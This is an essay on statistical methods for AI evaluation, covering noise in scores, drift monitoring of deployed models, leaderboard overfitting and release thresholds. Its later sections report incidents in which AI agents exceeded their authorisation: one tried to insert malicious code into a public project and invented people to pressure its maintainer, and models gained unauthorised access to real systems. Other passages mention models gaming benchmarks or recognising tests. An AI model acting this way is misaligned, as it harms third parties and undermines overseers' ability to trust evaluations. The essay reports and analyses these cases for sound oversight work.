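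Each result affects the next move only as part of an average. After n cycles, the operators can compare 2n batches made at the high temperature with 2n made at the low one. If single batches have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s/√n. To measure an effect of s/2 with a standard error of s/4, they need 16 cycles, or 80 batches. A plant that makes three batches a day would finish in four weeks.

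For the coding team, the same plan would need 80 training runs to measure an effect of 0.7 points, which would take 20 years at four runs a year. The information also costs the plant almost nothing, because it would have made the 80 batches anyway, while a lab would have to pay for nearly all of the 80 runs just to get that information.

### Deployed models that nobody has changed

Once a lab releases a model, it can collect thousands of results from the same weights, and it usually wants the model's behaviour to stay the same. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that keeping deployed models trustworthy is a problem of statistical process control. Xie suggests choosing a score, learning its normal behaviour and watching for persistent departures from it. An alarm could then lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie makes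 this case without an experiment, but several recent studies have tested parts of the idea.

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models about 100 short tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a word, and tested most of them daily. Over two weeks in August 2026, no model's scores showed a consistent trend, but the rankings kept changing. Without control limits to help separate real changes from noise, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues concluded that models may both improve and degrade after release.

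Answer noise could explain much of this. The two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%. If answer noise makes up the same share of the variance as in the coding team's test, each daily score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The weaker model would then score higher on about four days in ten, even if neither model changed.

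In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to almost 75% on 26 July, above those of two rivals that had recently beaten it, then fell below them again the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Changes after release may have lowered the scores, as Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest, but nine days of scores with no earlier baseline aren't enough to distinguish such an effect from chance.

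Even an unchanged model may not give independent results. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the averages of each set of ten answers. They suggest that providers may run models more cheaply when demand is high.

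*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found almost no effect of timing. A straight-line trend over the hours of the day explained less than 0.01% of the variance for every model tested, and separate terms for each hour and weekday also added little. The two studies differ less than they appear to, because Tschisgale and Wulff averaged ten answers at a time, which removes most of the random variation. Their cycles account for about 2% of the variance in single answers. They also tested only one question on one model. Anyone charting a deployed model can guard against such cycles by testing at the same hour each day and basing the control limits on several full weeks.

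Frequent checks can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 online model services for more than four months. Each check sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first tokens of its answer. A year of hourly checks on one service would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test. In trials on deliberately altered models, the method also detected small changes better than the algebra test did.

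Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's readings with the previous day's. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. The usual limits of three standard deviations would have been too tight. With 8,760 checks a year, they would give about 24 false alarms per service even if the results were normally distributed.

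The method flagged 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. It can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or show whether the answers got worse. A suspected change is therefore a reason to run a fuller evaluation.

A control chart's baseline also has to suit how the system is expected to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) applied Shewhart's limits to a simulated group of language-model agents that learned from each other as the correct answers to some questions changed. Limits calculated from an early period produced repeated false alarms as the group adapted, and recalculating them from the latest 200 steps avoided most of these. A fixed baseline suits a deployed model that should stay the same, but it would keep flagging the deliberate changes between a lab's successive training recipes.

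Researchers have also used these methods within a single answer. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes software that monitors a small model as it solves a maths problem and, after an alarm, has the model redo part of the solution. The developers set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy solutions would trigger an alarm. That threshold was 11.4 on one set of problems and 47.7 on another, so limits from one kind of task may be useless for another.

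### The evaluation pipeline

The software and judges that produce the scores are another process that a lab wants to keep stable. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies products whose developers use a language model to judge every answer. If the average mark falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. Li's solution is to have the judge regularly re-mark some answers from an anchor set, a fixed collection that people have already marked. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones must come from the judge.

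Li also tested what the paper calls the industry's default method, which repeats a significance test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the records in which nothing had changed. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test, and would reach 75% after only 27 independent tests at the 5% level.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each bet risks part of it. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the staff check it. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li instead told the judge to mark more strictly, the method identified the cause correctly in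 110 of 120 runs.

The scaffold around an agent can change too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the model fixed across successive versions of the scaffold. It attributes the differences in quality to the scaffold because repeated runs agreed on 87.7% of task outcomes. On a test of 500 tasks, disagreement on the other 12.3% means that the scores of two runs of the same version would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The agreement between runs therefore supports attributing a difference to the scaffold only when the difference is well above that size.

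### Repeats of a fixed baseline

A lab can also create a stable process by retraining one small model at regular intervals with the same recipe and evaluation, aiming for the same result each time. If the lab retrains the model every day, it can collect 100 scores in just over three months and then calculate proper control limits.

If the baseline has the same noise as the coding team's models, the chart would take an average of 44 days to detect a 1.5-point shift. Collecting ten answers to each problem would reduce the standard deviation between runs from 1.48 points to 0.92 and the average wait to 12 days. A cumulative sum chart would detect the shift even sooner.

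A control chart of repeated runs of the same baseline recipe can reveal a fault that would affect every recipe, such as an error in a software update or a damaged copy of the data. Because the baseline recipe hasn't changed, a signal would give the team reason to check the software, hardware and data before editing any recipe. The chart can't show whether the next large recipe is good.

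## Choosing between training recipes whose scores differ by less than the noise

A lab usually picks its next recipe by training a model with each of several candidates and comparing the scores. The differences are often smaller than the noise. A team that picks the top-scoring recipe in that case is selecting on noise, which does harm in a different way from tampering.

### The luck in the highest score

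Suppose the coding team trains one model with each of ten recipes. Every score has a standard error of 2 points, which covers random variation from both training and evaluation. If every recipe would average 70% over many runs, the best of the ten scores will still average about 73.1%, because the largest of ten normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero.

Choosing that recipe does no damage, unlike moving Deming's funnel, because the next model will be exactly as good as it would have been with any of the other nine recipes. The team's only mistake is believing that the recipe's true score is 73.1%.

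Choosing the recipe with the best score helps if the recipes really differ. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a variance of 5, with 1 from true quality and 4 from noise, and the best score is about 3.4 points above average. Under the shrinkage formula, a fifth of that lead is real and the rest is noise, so the chosen recipe is on average about 0.7 points better than one picked at random.

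When the team trains another model with the winning recipe, the score averages 70.7% instead of 73.4%, because the luck that helped the first model does not carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The second score will be lower than the first about seven times in eight, and at least two points lower about six times in ten. If the team drew the centre line of a control chart at 73.4%, nearly nine in ten later runs would fall below it, which would look like a lasting deterioration. If the team then edited the recipe to recover the lost points, it would be tampering, because its own method of selection caused the fall.

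The remedy is to train the winning recipe again and use only the new score as the baseline. Extra runs can also improve the choice of recipe, and using them to repeat existing candidates often helps more than using them to try new ones.

| Recipes tried | Runs of each | Total runs | Lead of the best score over the average | Part of the lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
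| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

Running ten recipes four times each finds as good a recipe as running a hundred once each, and it takes 40 runs instead of 100. The team also overestimates the chosen recipe's quality by much less.

### The case against waiting for a signal

The health economist Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that a health service choosing between treatments should ignore statistical significance and adopt the one with the highest expected net benefit. The same argument counts against keeping the current training recipe until another beats it by a statistically significant margin, as a team that distrusts small differences might do.

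The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* argues that the treatment with the higher estimated benefit is the better choice, however small its lead. The health service has to give patients one treatment or the other, and it can't put off the choice. Patients lose as much if it wrongly keeps the current treatment as they do if it wrongly switches to the new one, so the new treatment should not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

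Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, add that a significance test guards against a harmless mistake. The test limits the risk of declaring a difference between two treatments when there is none, but if the treatments are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a doctor prescribes. Likewise, it doesn't matter which of the ten equally good recipes a lab chooses.

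The cost of waiting can be large. Suppose a lab considers 20 changes to its recipe, one after another, and trains two new models for each comparison, one with the change and one without. The true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 2.09 points, as in the coding team's record. If changes are free and their effects add up, the lab can expect these total gains:

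- 3.4 points if it adopts every change that scores higher
- 0.7 points if it adopts only changes that are significant at the 5% level
- 0.1 points if it waits for a difference of three standard deviations

Most of the 3.4 points come from changes whose benefit the lab could never have demonstrated one at a time.

### When a change is worth its cost

By the same calculation, a lab that adopted every change that scored higher would adopt about ten of the 20, and three or four of those would make the model worse. Each change also takes work to carry out and check. An added data source needs maintenance for as long as it stays in the recipe, and it makes later faults harder to trace.

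A change may also do harm that the score does not measure. For example, adding more code to the training data might raise a coding score but make the model worse at conversation. Health economists try to combine all of a treatment's benefits and costs into one figure before they compare treatments, but a coding score covers only coding.

Labs can often postpone a decision. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* accepts that decision-makers can keep their money and wait for more evidence. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a health economics tutorial, says that delaying a decision may be better when adoption is difficult or costly to reverse, although patients may receive the worse treatment in the meantime.

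How long to wait depends on what more evidence would be worth. Bader and colleagues planned a trial of remote consultations for nursing-home residents with chronic wounds. They would keep adding patients until two more would cost more than the information they provided was worth, which meant stopping at 328. The coding team can make a similar calculation for its scores of 71% and 69%. The higher-scoring recipe has about a two-thirds chance of being better. If the team knew for certain which was better, the recipe it chose would be only 0.2 points better on average, so it should spend no more on further runs than it thinks 0.2 points are worth.

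These replies don't bring back the significance test. They add a cost to the calculation, and the rule becomes to switch when the shrunken gain exceeds the cost of switching. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, works through an example. A company is considering an innovation that costs C. Before any test, its benefit averages zero with a standard deviation of t, and an experiment measures the benefit with a standard error of s. The company should adopt the innovation if the measured benefit is more than

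C(1 + s²/t²).

Suppose C is $10,000 and t is $100,000. If the standard error is $10,000, the measured benefit has to exceed $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000, it has to exceed $20,000. Requiring two standard errors would raise these thresholds to $20,000 and $200,000, and so would reject many innovations worth having. It can also be too lenient. With a standard error of $1,000, an estimated benefit of $2,500 would be significant, but the innovation would lose the company about $7,500.

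The table shows how far a new recipe's score must be above the old one's for the coding team to switch, given the smallest real gain that would make the change worthwhile. It assumes that the effects of changes have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Cost of the change | Lead needed, one answer per problem | Lead needed, ten answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any |
| 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
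| 0.25 points | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 1 point | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

With one answer per problem, a 5% significance test would require a lead of 4.1 points every time. That threshold is right only if the change has drawbacks equivalent to losing about three-quarters of a point.

Gelman lists some good reasons to use significance tests anyway. They are a standard method, so other people can compare the results. A Bayesian analysis also has "lots of knobs you can turn", which gives researchers more ways to make mistakes or cheat. This flexibility is a serious problem for a lab, where the people who estimate the cost of a change and its likely effect may be the ones who proposed it. They could agree on both estimates before they see any scores.

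Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who published Gelman's post, objected in the comments that nobody can even call a result inconclusive without some threshold. That is a good argument about what a researcher may claim, but a team can adopt a recipe as the better bet without claiming to have shown that it is better.

### How well small models predict large ones

Labs usually compare recipes on small models and then use the winner for a large one, so the ranking has to hold at both sizes. Heineman and colleagues measured how often it does, using existing models with 60 million to a billion weights, trained on 25 different collections of text. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of collections that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones. Random guessing would give 50%.

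A benchmark's signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to checkpoint noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise predicted it alone. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, scores hardly moved between checkpoints, but the models' scores were also close together. The models' scores were further apart on a set of difficult school science questions, but they were also noisier.

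Heineman and colleagues then tried to reduce the noise by averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints. When they used the smallest models to predict the largest, decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, though it fell slightly on several individual benchmarks. Averaging only the large models' checkpoints raised accuracy on the 30-benchmark average to 69.5%, so some of the small models' apparent mistakes had come from noise in the large models' scores.

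Changing how they scored the answers helped more. They measured the probability the model gave the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. This probability changes gradually even when the model can't yet solve the problem. With models of 150 million weights as the predictors, the change raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 77.0% to 83.7%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 51%, barely better than chance, to 90%. The small models could solve hardly any of these problems, so their ordinary scores showed almost nothing about which recipe was better.

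Using fewer questions sometimes helped too. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, using only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. Of 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Like a significance test, decision accuracy has the weakness of counting every mistake equally. If a small model puts two recipes that differ by a tenth of a point in the wrong order, the lab loses almost nothing, but the mistake counts as much against the benchmark as one between recipes that differ by five points. A decision accuracy of 71% may therefore be less worrying than it sounds if most of the wrong pairs are close.

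The largest models in these comparisons had only a billion weights, and the biggest gap in size was about 17-fold. A recipe may also suit small models better than large ones, and a lab can't detect that by averaging more scores. If the lab knows from past projects how often this happens, it can add the extra uncertainty to s² in the switching rule, which raises the lead a recipe needs to justify a switch.

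### Using one test set many times

Training the winning recipe again reveals most of the luck in its score, but not the luck that comes from the test problems, because those stay the same. A lab that chooses each new recipe by its score on the same problems will gradually collect changes that help with those problems but not with programming in general. Some of the 3.4 points in the example of 20 changes could be specific to the test problems.

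Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much a test score can be inflated when the test set is also used to build the classifier. They generated a training set and a test set of 10,000 records each, and gave every record 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Nothing in the data could predict a label, so any classifier would be right about 50% of the time on fresh data. They then selected attributes that seemed related to the labels in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set.

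Their solution, the reusable holdout, limits what the researcher learns from the test set. Software hides the test data and compares the training result with the test result. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the software reports the test result with random noise added, and counts the report toward a fixed limit. In the experiment, a tolerance of four percentage points stopped the program from fitting itself to the test set, although the settings were less strict than the mathematical proof requires.

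A lab could copy this by developing its recipes on one set of 500 problems and withholding a second set from the team. The team would learn the score on the second set only when that score disagreed with the score on the first.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder records a new best score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old best score and never learns whether the new submission was slightly better or worse.

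Blum and Hardt also described an attack that works on an ordinary leaderboard. A competitor submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test of 4,000 questions, a competitor who knew nothing would score about 57% after 400 random submissions. The attack fails against the Ladder because very few random lists beat the previous best, so the competitor learns almost nothing about the rest.

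In an attack like this, the error in an ordinary leaderboard's scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply it by ten. The guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase raises that limit by only about a quarter.

One version of the Ladder computes the margin automatically as one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. For the coding team's 500 problems, that is about two points, so a team with a best score of 71% would need about 73% to set a new best. Blum and Hardt note that this corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15, much more lenient than the usual 0.05.

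Blum and Hardt tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition. They suggest that reusing a test set is sometimes harmless because people unintentionally behave like the Ladder, paying attention only when a new score is well above the old best.

A lab that used the Ladder would ignore small changes in its scores, as Deming advised, but for a different reason. Deming warned that adjusting a process in response to chance adds variation to its later output, even if every result comes from a new test. Blum and Hardt were concerned that teams learn something about a test's hidden answers from every score they see. Teams can change their methods as often as they like, and a new set of questions would remove the problem.

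The two reasons also lead to different advice about small improvements. If a team made three changes that each brought a real gain of 0.7 points, the Ladder would not record any of them individually, but a team that kept all three would pass the two-point margin with a total gain of 2.1 points. A lab that rejects every change below the margin would lose these gains, while the Ladder only delays credit for them.

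### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model, and AI companies have often quoted their rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish a score for only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

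To measure how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both with good results in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The first gap was well within the noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would land, on average, more than 20 points above its true level. This illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate Meta's advantage, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores. They acknowledged that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

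The site's operators replied that they published a score only for the model a company released, so that a company could not just report its highest test score. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted this reply on his blog and objected that a company could still enter dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and keep the others' scores hidden. The operators also defended testing before release as a way to find out what users prefer. According to the news site The Decoder, they said that if this testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing."

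A longer statement, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, said that all companies could test several versions and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

New votes remove the luck, for the same reason that the coding team's winning recipe scores lower on its next run. They remove it faster if the site discards the earlier votes. If the site instead pools 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, half of the original bias remains, and reducing the bias to a tenth takes 18,000 new votes.

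If a model scores well because it suits Arena's voters in particular, more votes would not remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but improved performance on other tasks only a little. A company that picks the best of many versions by their Arena scores may be selecting for the same narrow skill.

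The company can still be right to release the highest-scoring version, because that version is the most likely to be the best if the Arena measures what its customers want. But the winning score is a biased estimate of the model's quality, and outsiders can't correct the bias without knowing how many versions the company tried and how they scored. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every private result permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three.

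## Release decisions, where the two kinds of error cost different amounts

If a lab picks the worse of two nearly equal recipes, it loses a fraction of a point, whichever recipe that is. When a lab decides whether to release a model, one mistake can do much more harm than the other. If it holds back a safe model for a month, it loses a month's income and its customers go without the model's help. If it releases a dangerous model, other people may suffer harm that the lab cannot undo. The last condition behind Deming's rule, that errors in both directions do equal harm, therefore rarely holds for a release.

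### Control limits and specification limits

Shewhart's tolerance limits, also called specification limits, show whether a finished part is acceptable. According to JMP's software manual *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), the customer or the design sets specification limits, while control limits come from the process's own data. Minitab's *What are specification limits?* gives the example of a call centre that must answer calls within 30 seconds. It needs only an upper limit, because quicker is better. If the centre takes about 40 seconds day after day, its control chart shows no signal even though nearly every caller waits too long.

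A release limit is a specification limit, and for a harmful behaviour it sets only a maximum. If several successive versions of a model help with 3% of dangerous requests, the lab's chart will be flat, but every version will breach a limit of 1%. A model can also get worse and stay within the limit. Suppose harmful answers rise from 5 in 5,000 to 25 in 5,000. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 3,000 comparisons, so the team should look for a cause, even though the new rate of 0.5% is only half the limit.

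Holding back a model isn't tampering, because a lab can do it without changing the model's recipe. Similarly, the inspectors in Deming's wheel factory could reject a badly balanced wheel without anyone adjusting the process that made it.

### Six failures in 500 trials

Suppose a lab tests how often its models help with dangerous requests. The old model helped in 2 of 500 trials and the new one in 6 of 500. The release limit is 1%.

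If the two models had the same failure rate, each of the eight failures would be equally likely to come from either model, like eight coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as six to two occurs in 74 of the 256 possible sequences, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.29. By the usual standard, the lab has no evidence that the failure rate has changed.

That says little about whether the new model is acceptable. To estimate the chance that its true rate is above 1%, the lab can start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After six failures and 494 passes, the probability of each possible rate p is proportional to

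p⁶(1 − p)⁴⁹⁴.

About 76% of the total lies above the 1% limit, compared with 12% for the old model. A team that released the new model because the difference between the two wasn't significant would release one three times as likely to be over the limit as under it.

The uniform prior treats a failure rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 0.5%, which nobody who has tested a series of well-behaved models believes. If the lab's experience with earlier models suggests a rate of about 0.5%, and the lab gives that experience as much weight as 400 trials, the chance that the new model exceeds the limit falls to 32%. Because the result depends heavily on the prior, the lab should choose one before it sees the six failures.

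### How the cost ratio changes the decision

Let q be the chance that the model is over the limit, and suppose that wrongly releasing it costs R times as much as wrongly holding it. Taking the cost of wrongly holding as 1, the expected cost of releasing is qR and the expected cost of holding is 1 − q. The lab should release only if

R < (1 − q)/q.

The table applies this to several test results, using the uniform prior.

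| Harmful answers | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Release only if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 500 | 12% | 7 |
| 6 of 500 | 76% | 0.3 |
| 20 of 5,000 | about 1 in a million | about a million |
| 40 of 5,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 50 of 5,000 | 54% | 0.9 |
| 60 of 5,000 | 93% | 0.08 |

With six failures in 500 trials, releasing makes sense only if a needless delay would do more than three times as much harm as a bad release. A lab that considers a bad release ten times as harmful as a needless delay shouldn't have released the old model on its test result either, because two failures in 500 trials leave too much doubt.

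Such a lab would do better to keep testing. If it holds back the new model, there is a 24% chance that the model is acceptable and the delay is needless, so knowing the true rate would be worth 24% of the cost of a needless delay. If that cost is $10 million, the lab could spend up to $2.4 million to learn the true rate. Another 4,500 short requests would normally cost far less than that, although 4,500 runs of an agent that works for hours might not.

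Raising the number of trials from 500 to 5,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.5 points to 0.15. If the new model's rate really is 1.2%, the lab can expect about 60 failures and should be fairly sure that the model is over the limit. If the six failures were bad luck and the model is no worse than the old one seemed, the lab can expect about 20, which would show that it is under the limit. The extra trials need to include new requests, because ten answers to each of the same 500 requests would reduce only the answer noise. No number of trials would correct the result if the model recognizes the test.

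More trials help least when the true rate is close to the 1% limit, since 50 failures in 5,000 trials leave the odds about even that the rate is above it. But a mistake there also matters least, because a model with a rate of 1.05% does hardly more harm than one with a rate of 0.95%. In the table, every excess over the limit counts as equally bad. If a million people each made one such request, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 harmful answers and a rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000. A lab that can put a value on the harm from each answer could base its decision on the expected total harm instead of the limit.

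### What no failures in 300 trials shows

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true rate p is 0.99%, the chance of a clean run of 300 trials is 5%. Such a run therefore gives a 95% upper bound just under 1%, which barely meets a lab's 1% limit. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean trials is 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about three million.

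A confidence level also implies a cost ratio. If a lab releases a model only when it is 95% sure the rate is under the limit, it is acting as if a bad release costs 19 times as much as a needless delay. People often accept 95% out of habit, even if they would never agree on a value for R.

The clean-run standard rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.4%, well under the limit, would complete 300 trials without a failure only 30% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and still be strict. If the lab runs 2,000 trials and accepts up to 12 failures, a model exactly at the limit passes about 4% of the time, and the 0.4% model passes 94% of the time.

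### Whether one bad transcript justifies a change

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did in one trial. Suppose the transcript of one of the six harmful answers is alarming, and someone proposes retraining the model so that it never gives such an answer again. Deming would have called this tampering. In a passage that Shraim quotes, he warned that reacting this way to a faulty item also raises costs.

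The arithmetic supports him if each of the 500 requests had the same 1.2% chance of getting a harmful answer. In that case, the six that got one were no different from the others. Training the model to refuse those six would lower the expected number of failures in the next test from 6 to 5.93, and might cause unintended changes in other behaviour.

Patching does a different kind of damage if the model fails those six requests every time. The next test would then show no failures, but the model could still fail just as often on new requests of the same kind, so the lab could no longer use the test to estimate how often the model fails. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this worry about the alignment benchmarks that AI companies report, which test whether models behave as intended. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models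 to game the benchmarks.

The lab can find out which situation it is in by sending each of the six requests another 50 times. If each fails at most once, the original failures were probably due to chance. If one fails 40 times, something about that request is causing the failures, and the team can write new requests that share that feature to see how far the problem extends.

A transcript can also reveal the cause of a result. In Shraim's catapult experiment, one shot in the first stage fell outside the control limits, and the team traced it to a slip of the hand, which a count of good and bad shots would not have revealed.

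The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a more serious case. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access enabled. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

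Nine in 43 is 21%, but that figure is hard to interpret. The transcripts show that in a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had all the instructions they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, but that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this alone warranted attention.

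AISI's reasoning is compatible with Deming's, because a single event can be a signal when a stable process should almost never produce it. Deming's faulty item came from a process that everyone knew would produce a few faulty items. But if people had believed that models did something like this less than once in a million runs, the chance of seeing it even once in 122 runs would have been less than about one in 8,000.

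The response can also address the system, not just the one case. AISI tightened its network controls, introduced monitoring during tests and added checks that the intended solution works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one transcript in depth and then the other eight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the company's models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which Anthropic had described in earlier reports. A recurring fault is a better reason to change a recipe than a single transcript, but people who expect a particular fault may be too quick to see it in the next transcript.

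Interpreting cases is uncertain. When OpenAI audited the faulty coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, its engineers' judgements of what was wrong overlapped with its AI agents' in 74% of cases.

Once a team has a possible cause, it can go back to counting cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found the same four cases and no others as serious. However, a search that misses up to about half of such cases could also find all four, and its designers already knew what those four looked like.

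### The case against too much caution

Even if a bad release could do a hundred times as much harm as a delay, a lab that holds a model whenever anything looks wrong can end up holding most of its good models, because false alarms add up across tests. Suppose a lab tests a model for 20 harmful behaviours with the 2,000-trial plan, and the true rate of each is 0.4%, which is acceptable. The model has a 6% chance of failing each test, but about a 73% chance of failing at least one if the results are independent. To avoid this, the lab would have to allow for the number of tests when it set the limits.

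Every alarm also takes time to investigate. The first stage of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, more than two million for each real incident, and the company used Claude to review them. People who have investigated dozens of alarms and found nothing are likely to look less carefully at the next one. Delaying a release can itself be unsafe, because customers keep using the old model, which may be worse than the new one in some other respect.

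Frequent alarms also give a team practice in explaining them away. Suppose someone rereads the six harmful answers and argues that two were borderline. Counting those two as passes leaves 4 in 500, or 0.8%, which is under the limit, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% falls from 76% to 44%. Both answers may be borderline, but nobody had the same incentive to reread the 494 passes for borderline failures.

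The two errors still do different amounts of harm, but a lab should include the later effects of false alarms when it estimates R. It may also protect people better with a few well-designed limits than with many strict ones.

### Limits and sample sizes fixed in advance

A lab can reduce motivated reasoning by writing down the limit, the number of trials and the scoring rules before the test. The number of trials matters as much as the limit. Suppose a lab requires 300 clean trials, but after each failed attempt it makes a patch that has no effect and runs a fresh 300. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one attempt and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A lab that may want to test further can specify in advance when it will add trials and how it will combine the results.

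In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that AI companies will keep to their limits when it matters. He predicts that if a model technically crosses a limit but seems harmless, the company will change the limit or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically under the limit. Even so, he would like them to honour limits in cases that they think shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

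There is a good argument for flexible limits. People set them before they know how well the test will work, and the test may turn out to be faulty, as SWE-Bench Pro did. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, or they would never dare to adopt a strict one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over how far this should go. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company's latest safety policy had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

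A lab could keep some flexibility by applying a relaxed limit only to models it hasn't yet tested. If the old limit really was too strict, this rule delays one release needlessly, but it also keeps the lab from relaxing the limit just to release a model that failed it.

### How safety frameworks treat uncertainty

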